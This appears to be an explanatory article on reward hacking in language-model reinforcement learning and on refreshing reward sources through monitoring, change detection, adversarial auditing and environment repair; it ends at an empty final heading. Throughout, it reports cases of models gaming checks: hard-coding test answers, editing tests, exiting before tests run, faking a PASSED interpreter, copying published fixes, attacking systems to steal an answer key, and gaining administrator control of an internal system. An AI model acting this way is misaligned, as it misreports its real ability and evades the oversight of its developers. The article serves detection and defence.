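# Updating reward sources during training as models learn to exploit them

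## What reward sources are and what it means to refresh one

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. The model being trained is called the policy, a term for any rule that chooses outputs, and whatever produces the score is the reward source. A reward source may be a program, another model or a group of people, and it rarely measures exactly what the developer wants. When a policy learns to score well without doing the intended task, the developer has to change the reward source, often during training.

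### The training loop

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes several outputs for each prompt, the reward source gives every output a number, and an update to the policy's weights makes the outputs with higher numbers likelier. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common version of the method, "higher" means higher than the other outputs for the same prompt. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, write this comparison as an advantage:

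$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and $G$ is the number of outputs in the group. Suppose the policy writes four programs and one passes its tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the passing program has an advantage of 0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each. The update raises the probability of the passing program and lowers that of the others. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

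Baldo and colleagues used 32 prompts per step with 16 outputs each. Over 200 steps, that makes about 100,000 scored outputs, far more than a team could read as they came in.

### Four reward sources

A verifier is a program that runs checks, such as unit tests on code or a comparison with a known answer in mathematics. It takes little computation and gives consistent results, but it misses anything its author did not think to check. METR, a group that tests what AI models can do on their own, describes an example in its post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its code searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation on which the timing depended, so the routine appeared correct and almost infinitely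 fast. METR was evaluating o3 and gave it no reward, but takes such behaviour as evidence of what the model learned in training.

A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score outputs, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Judges can grade work that no program can check, such as medical advice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward, and a stronger reference panel regraded the same outputs. The weak judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. On medical prompts, the share of newly granted credit that was wrong by the panel's standard started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

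A reward model is a network that developers train on pairs of outputs, after people have marked which of the two they prefer. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers output $y^+$ to output $y^-$ for prompt $x$. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for $y^+$ gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on such a score alone, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A story-writing model ended up using the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the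 prompt.

The remaining source is human raters. In language-model training, their comparisons usually reach the policy through a reward model, because people cannot score every output live. Policies can exploit raters' mistakes too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recalls an early robotics case in which a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball and looked to the human observer as if it had grabbed it. With text, raters' weaknesses are milder and more pervasive. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters tend to favour answers that agree with them and long answers, which seem more thorough. A reward model trained on their choices learns both preferences.

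### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

An exploit is a way to earn reward without doing what the task intends, and using one is called reward hacking. For example, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race and repeatedly caught fire, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

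Wang and colleagues write $r^*$ for what the developer wants and $\tilde r$ for the score used in training. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs with high $\tilde r$ at the expense of $r^*$. They also cite a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, which requires expected performance on the true objective to fall. That would exclude a policy that picks up a few exploits while its honest work improves faster. Developers tend to use a looser definition that includes such a policy. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) applies the term whenever a model fools its training process and earns reward without completing the task.

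Overoptimisation occurs when measured reward keeps rising over a training run while true quality falls. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model rose, but its actual game score fell sharply. Baldo and colleagues saw a milder decline in counselling, where the reward model's score rose throughout training but quality on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the loss, but it would also have given up whatever further training could have added under a better reward.

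### Why an accurate source becomes inaccurate

A reward source can go bad without anyone touching it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain this as distribution shift, meaning that the outputs to be scored no longer resemble those on which the reward model learned. Developers collect comparisons on outputs from the starting policy, $\pi^1$, and fit the reward model to them. Call the best possible fit on those outputs $\theta^\circ$. By step $i$ the policy writes differently, and some other setting $\theta^*$ would fit its new outputs best. If $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$ is the reward model's average error on the new outputs, then

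$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first step. More labels on the old outputs do not close the gap. The network cannot match human preferences everywhere, so the fitting procedure makes it accurate where the data lie, and the policy has moved elsewhere.

Selection makes the drift worse. Outputs that the source scores too high get a positive advantage and become more common, while those it scores too low become rare. The remaining errors are therefore mostly ones that raise the model's reward. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, concludes that a one-time correction stops holding after the next round of training.

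The same thing happens to a verifier. Its code stays the same throughout training, but the number of outputs it scores wrongly changes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a small case in which a model must replace each of six symbols with a two-digit code and write out all twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Every correct answer passes, but an answer whose first ten digits are wrong earns the same reward if its last two are right.

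How fast a source decays depends on its quality. In the rubric experiments, a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed close to the reference panel, and its rate of wrongly granted credit on medical prompts stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Developers can also slow the decay by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from its starting point. The penalty keeps outputs closer to those the reward model scores reliably, but it also limits how far the policy can improve.

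### The refresh cycle

A refresh is any change developers make to a reward source because the policy has changed or found an exploit. It has five steps: notice, diagnose, repair, validate and resume training.

Exploits are hard to notice because a successful one makes the reward curve look better. METR searched for them by inspecting unusually high scores and, separately, by having another model read the transcripts. On one set of runs, both methods found the same two cases, the transcript reader alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. *No Free Checker* describes another test, which is to score the outputs again with verifiers that weren't used in training, because a real improvement shows up under both the training verifiers and the new ones.

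Diagnosis means finding which part of the reward reinforces the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality stood out because it favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

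The repair depends on the source. An engineer edits a test or a judge's instructions, or the team retrains a reward model or gives its raters new guidance. METR advises developers to patch the scoring function when a monitor catches an exploit, and warns against simply punishing the model. Penalising the exploits a monitor catches also makes the model more likely to learn exploits the monitor cannot see.

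Validation should show that the exploit no longer earns reward and that legitimate solutions still do. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) includes this check in an automated loop. A "hacker" model reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without solving the task. A judge separates real exploits from legitimate solutions, and a "fixer" model repairs the verifier. The loop accepts a repair only after validation, and the hacker then attacks the repaired version.

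Training can then resume from the current weights or from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that predates the exploit. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is called a rollback. Anthropic chose a rollback in February 2026 and lost three days of training. A rollback discards legitimate progress along with the exploit, and it works only if the developer can tell roughly when the exploit began.

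Turnaround is the time from an exploit's first appearance to training under a corrected reward. It consists of detection, repair (which includes diagnosis), validation and return to training. Unless someone pauses the run, the policy keeps learning from the faulty reward during this time, so turnaround is measured in training steps as well as hours. Turnaround varies widely. In the system that Baldo and colleagues built, a language model reads 32 outputs every five steps and drafts penalties for habits that the reward model seems to reward too highly. Each new penalty takes effect in the next batch after it is ready. By contrast, OpenAI clearly saw the goblin habit in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality the following March.

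### Speed against reach

An engineer can edit a unit test in minutes, but the edit repairs only one task. A large training run uses many environments, each a task with its own instructions, tools and scoring method, so even quick repairs can add up to a long backlog. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

A reward model, by contrast, scores every prompt with one network, so one correction reaches all of them. But developers normally need outputs from the current policy, new comparisons and another round of training to make that correction. Ackermann and colleagues describe new human comparisons as costly and time-consuming, and consider retraining after every policy update computationally infeasible.

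A change to a judge's shared rubric can take effect at the next batch on every task that uses it, so a badly worded change can disturb scores that were sound. New instructions for human raters are quick to write, but they do not change the policy's reward until the raters have labelled new pairs and developers have retrained the reward model on those pairs.

### What a late refresh leaves behind

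Correcting a reward does not erase what the policy has already learned from it. If a developer removes a bonus for the word "goblin", outputs with and without the word score the same, so training no longer pushes its frequency up or down and the word stays about as common as it was. A repaired verifier does better because the exploit now earns 0 and an honest solution earns 1, but this only helps in groups where the policy still produces an honest solution. If all sixteen outputs use the exploit, they all score 0, every advantage is zero, and the policy keeps using the exploit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar point about reward models, whose errors become difficult to correct once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives.

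The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models persisted in this way after the reward that caused them was removed. The reward had applied only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality, and outputs containing the words ended up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the model was released with the habit, and OpenAI had to suppress it with an instruction in the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

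*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares removing a hacking habit with preventing it. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on examples that included hacks, then tried three remedies during reinforcement learning, each of which brought hacking below 20%. When they instead deleted the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero for the whole run. This result favours rolling the model back over training the habit out, though it comes from one small model on a puzzle task, and fine-tuning on clean examples only approximates a rollback.

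Training on an exploitable reward source can also lead to misbehavior that goes beyond the original exploit. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model then attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which the checkpoint it started from never did. The experiment deliberately used heavy exposure to hackable environments, and Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

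Rogero describes a case in which OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in July 2026, revoked the access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. A learned habit or remaining vulnerabilities in the system could explain this, and a rollback would have addressed only the habit.

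## How quickly exploits spread and when to refresh

Developers need to correct a reward before an exploit spreads. It is hard to judge from a training chart how long they have, because an exploit can stay below 1% of outputs for half the time it takes to spread and then dominate them within a few dozen steps. A simple growth model explains this pattern and gives a rough deadline for refreshing the reward.

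### A model of growth

Suppose the policy uses an exploit with probability $p$ and otherwise attempts the task honestly, and that the exploit earns $\Delta$ more reward. The average output then earns $p\Delta$ more than an honest one, so the exploit beats the average by $(1-p)\Delta$. In an idealised update, a behaviour grows in proportion to how common it already is and how far it beats the average:

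$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Here $t$ counts training steps and $\eta$ sets how strongly each step responds to reward. Biologists use the same equation, the replicator equation, to describe how a fitter variant spreads through a population. Dividing both sides by $p(1-p)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta\Delta$$

The quantity after $d/dt$ is the log-odds of the exploit, which rises by the same amount at every step. If $\eta\Delta = 0.1$, the odds grow by about 10.5% per step. The table shows how an exploit that starts at one output in 10,000 spreads, and the chance that a random check of 32 outputs contains it.

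| Exploit's share of outputs | Steps since 0.01% | Chance that 32 outputs include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 23 | 3% |
| 1% | 46 | 27% |
| 10% | 70 | 97% |
| 50% | 92 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 114 | almost 100% |

The exploit gains about one percentage point in the first 46 steps and 49 points in the next 46. It reaches 90% after 22 more steps. Nothing about the learning changes at step 46. The takeoff looks sudden because the earlier hundredfold increase happens near zero, where it is hard to see on a chart of percentages.

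The last column comes from $1-(1-p)^n$, the chance of at least one exploit among $n$ random outputs. A 95% chance of finding an exploit that appears in 1% of outputs requires reading about 300 outputs, and one that appears in 0.1% requires about 3,000. Repeated checks help. Reading 32 outputs every five steps, as Baldo and colleagues did, gives a 56% chance of having seen the exploit by the time it reaches 1% of outputs, and an 89% chance ten steps later. These figures assume that the reader recognises the exploit on sight.

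An exploit caught at 1% of outputs is 46 steps from making up half of them. If a step takes ten minutes, the team has under eight hours to diagnose the fault, fix it, validate the fix and restart training.

### Where real training departs from the model

The steady rise in log-odds comes from natural gradient ascent, a method that sizes its steps by how much they change the output probabilities. Ordinary gradient training does not work this way. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes its path as a "warped" version of the replicator equation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation that starts more slowly:

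$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

$L$ is the log-odds of a behaviour, $\pi$ is its share of outputs, $g$ is its reward advantage in standard deviations, and $\kappa$ is a constant fitted to training data. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the behaviour makes up half of outputs and about 0.01 when it makes up 1%. Under this equation, the climb from 0.01% to 1% takes about 90 times as long as the climb from 1% to 50%, so a behaviour can stay rare for a long time and then spread abruptly. The equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements made before training and a constant from earlier fitting.

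Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives figures that fall between those given by the two equations. The AI company trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. The last column below shows the average rise in log-odds per step.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% | Average rise in log-odds per step |
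|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

Under the idealised model, the last column would be constant, but the rare words climbed more slowly than that. "Copper" took about four times as long as "forgotten" to reach half of all stories, while the idealised model predicts 2.3 times as long and the slower equation predicts about 20. The starting shares are rough, since 0.16% would be a single story in 640, but even the rarest word was in close to half of all stories by the end of the run. A rare exploit therefore takes longer to become a problem, but developers can't dismiss it just because it hardly ever appears at the start.

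Both equations also treat growth as smooth, but training can only reinforce outputs the policy samples. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $K$ outputs contains no success, and so provides no learning signal, as $(1-p)^K$, where $p is the chance that a single output succeeds. The same formula applies to exploits on a task the policy cannot solve honestly, with $p$ as the exploit rate. If that rate is 0.01%, a batch of 512 outputs contains an exploit about once every 20 steps, so when the exploit starts to spread depends on chance. Fine-tuning on data that contains exploits can remove this delay. In *Countdown-Code*, hacks in about 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples were enough for reinforcement learning to amplify them.

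The reward advantage also changes during training. If a test gives a reward of 1 for a pass, an exploit always passes, and honest attempts pass with probability $q$, then $\Delta = 1-q$. The exploit therefore spreads quickly on tasks the policy can't yet do and slowly on those it has nearly mastered. Prime Intellect saw something similar when it varied how it scored the visible task. The hidden word reached half of outputs in 38 steps when the model had to pass every check at once, which it almost never managed, and in 77 steps when it earned partial credit on seven checks. But a visible task that was already solved did little to slow the spread (47 steps), because only the hidden word could still raise the score.

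When a model can use several exploits, the one that earns the most reward eventually dominates, even if another is more common at first. A team that looks only at the most frequent failure may fix the wrong one. In one of the coding environments studied in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), flawed programs that passed only the visible example tests were fairly common at first and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

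### Measured onsets

The early evidence for abrupt change came from comparing policies of different sizes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic control, glucose monitoring and an Atari game, then trained policies of different sizes on them. In four of the nine cases, true reward fell sharply once the policy passed a certain size. One traffic reward measured average speed instead of commute time. Small policies merged a car onto the highway, slowing others slightly, while large ones stopped the car on the ramp so that everyone else could drive faster. These "phase transitions" show that a reward that works for a small model may fail for a larger one, but they provide little evidence about how fast an exploit spreads within one run.

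Deng and colleagues measured the onset of hacking in 325 runs on programming problems, defining it as the first step at which at least half of the outputs hack. A higher hacking rate before training did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset, and onset varied between runs with the same settings. Onset came earlier with more outputs per prompt, presumably because the policy found the exploit sooner. It also came earlier when easy problems were put first, perhaps because honest solutions are rare on the hard problems that come later.

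They then fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under new settings. The simulator's error was 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs with those settings. They also used the simulator to choose orderings of the problems, and these delayed onset by 96.6% on average. A developer could use such a forecast to decide when to start checking more often, but the simulator needs a detector that recognises hacking and earlier runs in which hacking occurred.

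Exploits of model judges vary more in timing. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge in each of eight settings. The policy learned to exploit six of them, starting between step 68, for blessing phrases in medical answers, and step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task. It exploited features earlier when they already tended to accompany good answers. In five of the six runs the exploit then spread quickly, but the exploit of a bias towards a rigid format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When asked directly for that format, the model produced it only 66% of the time, against 95% or more for the other features. An exploit that is hard to carry out can therefore spread gradually.

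EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit coding tests very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. When one model starts hacking is therefore a poor guide to when another will.

Hacking can return much faster than it first emerged. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on exploitable tests, and hacking rose above 25% of outputs near step 164 and stayed there. They later switched to complete tests for 80 steps, which cut hacking from 40% to 3%. When they restored the faulty tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps. Restarting from 3% is enough to explain this speed in the growth model, which gives the same 22 steps with $\eta\Delta = 0.11$. A team that reopens a loophole by accident, for example by restoring an old version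 of a test, has much less time to respond than it had the first time.

### Scheduled and triggered refresh

A scheduled refresh happens every $k$ steps or every week, whether or not anyone has seen a problem. Between two refreshes, an exploit's odds can grow by a factor of $e^{k\eta\Delta}$. With $\eta\Delta = 0.1$, this factor is 1.6 when refreshes are five steps apart, 10 when they are 23 steps apart, and almost 150 when they are 50 steps apart. At ten minutes per step, a week contains about 1,000 steps, but the exploit in the first table takes only 114 steps to go from 0.01% to 90%, so a weekly refresh would usually come after the exploit had taken over.

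Frequent refreshes are practical only if each one takes few resources and is largely automatic. They also don't guarantee that an exploit gets fixed. If developers label 32 random outputs for each refresh, the labels will usually miss an exploit that appears in 1% of outputs, and the new reward will still favor it.

A triggered refresh starts when a signal crosses a threshold. It saves work in quiet periods and can happen well before the next scheduled refresh, but it won't start if the signal misses the exploit. The signal can also come too late, as often happens in fraud detection, where confirmed labels may arrive long after the payments. Triggers therefore work best alongside a slower schedule that refreshes the reward source even when no trigger fires.

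### Signals that can trigger a refresh

The classic sign of overoptimisation is a training reward that rises while the score on a held-out benchmark, graded by a different method, falls. However, the benchmark can miss small exploits. With 500 questions and 70% accuracy, chance alone moves the score by about two points either way, which is enough to hide an exploit that spoils 1% of answers. Sometimes the score still falls before hacking takes hold. In the coding run by Beigi, Jin and Huang, the share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked near step 100, about 60 steps before sustained hacking began. Before then, programs that passed the training tests but only part of the full set had already become common.

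A monitor that reads every output can react to the first few exploits if it recognises them. Wang, Hao and colleagues tried two monitors that looked at one step at a time, and both missed the hacking in three of six runs. An agent that could compare early and late outputs and run its own statistics found the hacking in all six runs, and placed its onset within 16 steps of the reference onset in five. The agent worked from training logs and had both early and late checkpoints, so this result is better evidence for using it to choose a rollback point than to give live warnings.

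Jumps in average reward or output length are easy to track, but they come late. An exploit that appears in 1% of outputs raises average reward by only 1% of the extra reward it earns. Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of takeoff, when the hidden word was already in 34% to 58% of outputs. This is expected because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of outputs that earn it, and this is highest when $p$ is 50%. Longer outputs are also an ambiguous sign, because a policy may write more when it reasons more carefully.

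Odd changes in style can be informative even when they earn no reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that reinforcement learning also amplifies traits the reward does not target, as training shifts probability between outputs. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the shares of nine other words it tracked, including "iron" and "river", moved by more than five percentage points.

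Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for signs that precede hacking. They showed the policy a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Their score, the share of programs for which the policy answered all three questions correctly, passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later. Forty steps would be enough for an automated repair and perhaps for a quick manual one. But the researchers picked the 0.35 threshold after seeing the runs, and the questions covered exploits they had planted.

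EleutherAI tried to estimate exploit rates too low to measure by sampling. It started the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely that text was. Early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, but their trend separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not. The test used supervised fine-tuning and mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models that were not, a far easier task than forecasting a reinforcement learning run. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports another possible sign, which is that the main direction of the weight updates drifted more in a hacking run than in a clean one between steps 20 and 80.

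### Change detection

These signals are all noisy, so a team has to decide how large a movement justifies stopping a run. A standard statistical method for this is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up evidence of a change across steps instead of judging each step alone.

Suppose a monitor reads 500 outputs per step and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, which makes five flags in a typical step. The team wants an alarm if the typical number rises to ten. With $x_t$ flags at step $t$, and treating the flags as independent random events, the test computes

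$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t\ln 2 - 5)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. At five flags per step the sum tends to fall by about 1.5, so it stays near zero. At ten it climbs by about 1.9 per step.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains. To average at least $N$ steps between false alarms, the team can set $b = \ln N$. For 1,000 steps, $b$ is 6.9 and the alarm comes about four steps after the change. For a million steps, $b$ is 13.8 and the delay is about seven steps. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only three or four steps to the delay, so a team that pauses training at every alarm can use a high threshold. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the statistician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms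 become very rare.

That result assumes a sudden change between two known patterns, but an exploit grows gradually. In the growth example, if a monitor caught every use, the sum would pass 6.9 at about the time the exploit reached 1%, about 46 steps before it reached 50%. If the monitor caught only half the uses, the alarm would come about seven steps later. Average reward is a poor input for the test because it should rise during successful training. A measure that should stay level is better, such as the rate of monitor flags or the gap between the training score and an independent score for the same outputs. Even these can drift as honest outputs change, so the team has to re-estimate the normal level from time to time.

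In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested a simpler anomaly detector that measured how far a policy's actions were from those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every version they reported did little better than chance, or worse than chance, on at least one task. What a detector measures therefore matters at least as much as the statistics applied to the measurements.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine a schedule with a trigger. They leave the reward model unchanged and train a small classifier, the Auditor, to recognise outputs that exploit it. The Auditor estimates the probability that an output is genuine from the reward model's internal activations. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a copy of the starting policy that is rewarded for high scores and for outputs the Auditor classifies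 as genuine.

For the first 200 steps, the Auditor receives one update for every five of the Hacker's, so that both can develop a basic strategy. After that, the Auditor is updated only when its average confidence that recent Hacker outputs are genuine is above 0.5, which means the Hacker is evading detection. Below that threshold, the Auditor stays fixed while the Hacker searches for a new way to evade detection.

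A replay buffer holds up to 1,000 past Hacker outputs that looked suspicious and still fooled the Auditor. Each update mixes some of them with current outputs so the Auditor does not forget an old exploit while learning a new one. When the buffer is full, the system discards examples the Auditor now recognises easily. The Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of past Auditors so that it does not react to every small update.

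In a second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train the policy they intend to keep. They multiply each reward by the Auditor's confidence raised to a power $\gamma$:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an output that the Auditor scores as 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one scored at 20% keeps 4%.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B compare this method with ordinary training and with retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's outputs.

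| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained once | Adversarial Reward Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved at first try | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The method reduced all three kinds of exploit without hurting coding performance, though gaming remained almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. Updating the Auditor after every three Hacker updates instead of five raised gaming to 24.1%, because an Auditor that learns too fast leaves the Hacker with too little signal to find new exploits. Updating it after every ten raised gaming to 22.2%, because an Auditor that learns too slowly misses new exploits. Skipping the warm-up raised gaming to 25.5%,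 and using a buffer of 250 outputs raised it to 25.0%.

These tests don't show that a trigger beats a fixed schedule, because the researchers did not run the whole first stage on a fixed schedule for comparison. Doubling the warm-up to 400 steps, which keeps the fixed schedule for longer, made almost no difference. No refresh takes place while the final policy trains. Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a strongly adversarial Hacker can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. However, if the policy finds an exploit that the Hacker missed, the frozen Auditor cannot learn it, and developers would need one of the other triggers to detect it.

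## Repairing environments after an exploit is found

When a monitor flags a training transcript, the team has to work out whether the policy used an exploit, which part of the environment allowed it, and how to fix it without rejecting legitimate solutions. The flaw may be in the instructions, the files in the workspace, the policy's tools and network access, or the tests. Most published accounts concern coding environments, where the repair is often a short edit, but choosing the right edit and checking it is harder than making it.

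### A worked example

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the most common word in a text, and the tests run it on three short texts. The policy can read the test file, so it submits a function that contains a table of those three texts and their answers. The function passes all the tests and earns a reward of 1, although it would fail on any other text.

A monitor flags the table, and an engineer reads the transcript to decide whether it is an exploit. It clearly is one here, but a function that converts month names to numbers could legitimately contain a table. The engineer takes the environment out of training and adds 50 texts that the policy cannot read. The exploit should now fail, and solutions known to be honest should still pass.

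Some of the honest solutions fail too. In one hidden text, "cat" and "dog" appear four times each. The reference solution returns whichever word appears first in the text, and the hidden test accepts only that answer, but the instructions don't mention ties. A function that returns the alphabetically first word follows the instructions but gets no reward. The engineer can add the tie rule to the instructions, change the test to accept either word, or delete the text. After another round of checks, the environment goes back into training.

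If nobody notices the problem with ties, the repair can make the next exploit spread faster. Suppose honest attempts pass 60% of the time before the repair and 30% after it. An exploit that always passes then has a reward advantage of 0.7 instead of 0.4, and its log-odds rise 75% faster in the growth model. If every honest solution fails, only exploits receive any reward.

Policies special-case tests in real training data as well. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined transcripts that developers had kept for training because the submitted code passed its tests. One program skipped an item whenever its path matched the one in the test. Another recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table.

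### Closing the gap

A repair fixes the most tasks when the fault is in code that many tasks share. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described an early case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). The policy learned to end the program with a success code before all the tests had run, and to raise an exception that made the test framework skip the tests. Both tricks worked across many coding tasks, so it made sense to repair the shared test code instead of each task. For example, shared code can require every expected test to report a pass.

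Environments built from real software projects have another weakness, which is that the project's own fix may still be within reach. During early training for *Maco-RL* (2026), models read fixes in the project's version history and copied finished code from a build folder. The developers deleted these leftovers, and they restored protected test files before scoring. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how common such exploits were before its developers repaired their environments:

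| What the policy did | Incidence before repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to a single entry while the policy works |
| Edited the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
| Downloaded the fix | 1.9% | Block outside network access |

Blocking access to published solutions can show how much of a score came from copying. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a widely used set of 731 coding tasks and found that a frontier model had copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those 351.

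Hidden tests are also unreliable if the policy can tamper with the machine that runs them. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED" and receive full marks without editing any source code. They now copy the agent's changes into a clean container and run the tests there. *Beam Model Technical Report* and *One to More, More to One* (2026) also score submissions in a separate environment. *One to More, More to One* removed future versions from the project history but kept the tags on earlier ones, because some projects read their version number from those tags and would otherwise fail to build.

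Correcting individual scores can limit the damage while engineers repair an environment. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, a grader model compares the attempts at a task and sets the reward to zero for any that it confirms relied on a leaked answer. In a group of 16 attempts with four exploits, four honest solutions and eight failures, this correction would raise each honest solution's advantage from 0.5 to 0.75 and lower each exploit's from 0.5 to −0.25.

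Xiaomi also audited transcripts throughout training and used the findings to repair environments. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of outputs throughout the run. With about 25,000 outputs per step, that could still mean nearly 500 confirmed hacks in a step, not counting any the grader missed. Missed hacks keep their reward, which is one reason to repair the environment as well as correct the scores. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that policies could still earn reward through shortcuts after the known leaks were closed, so a monitor was kept running during training.

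### Checking that honest solutions still pass

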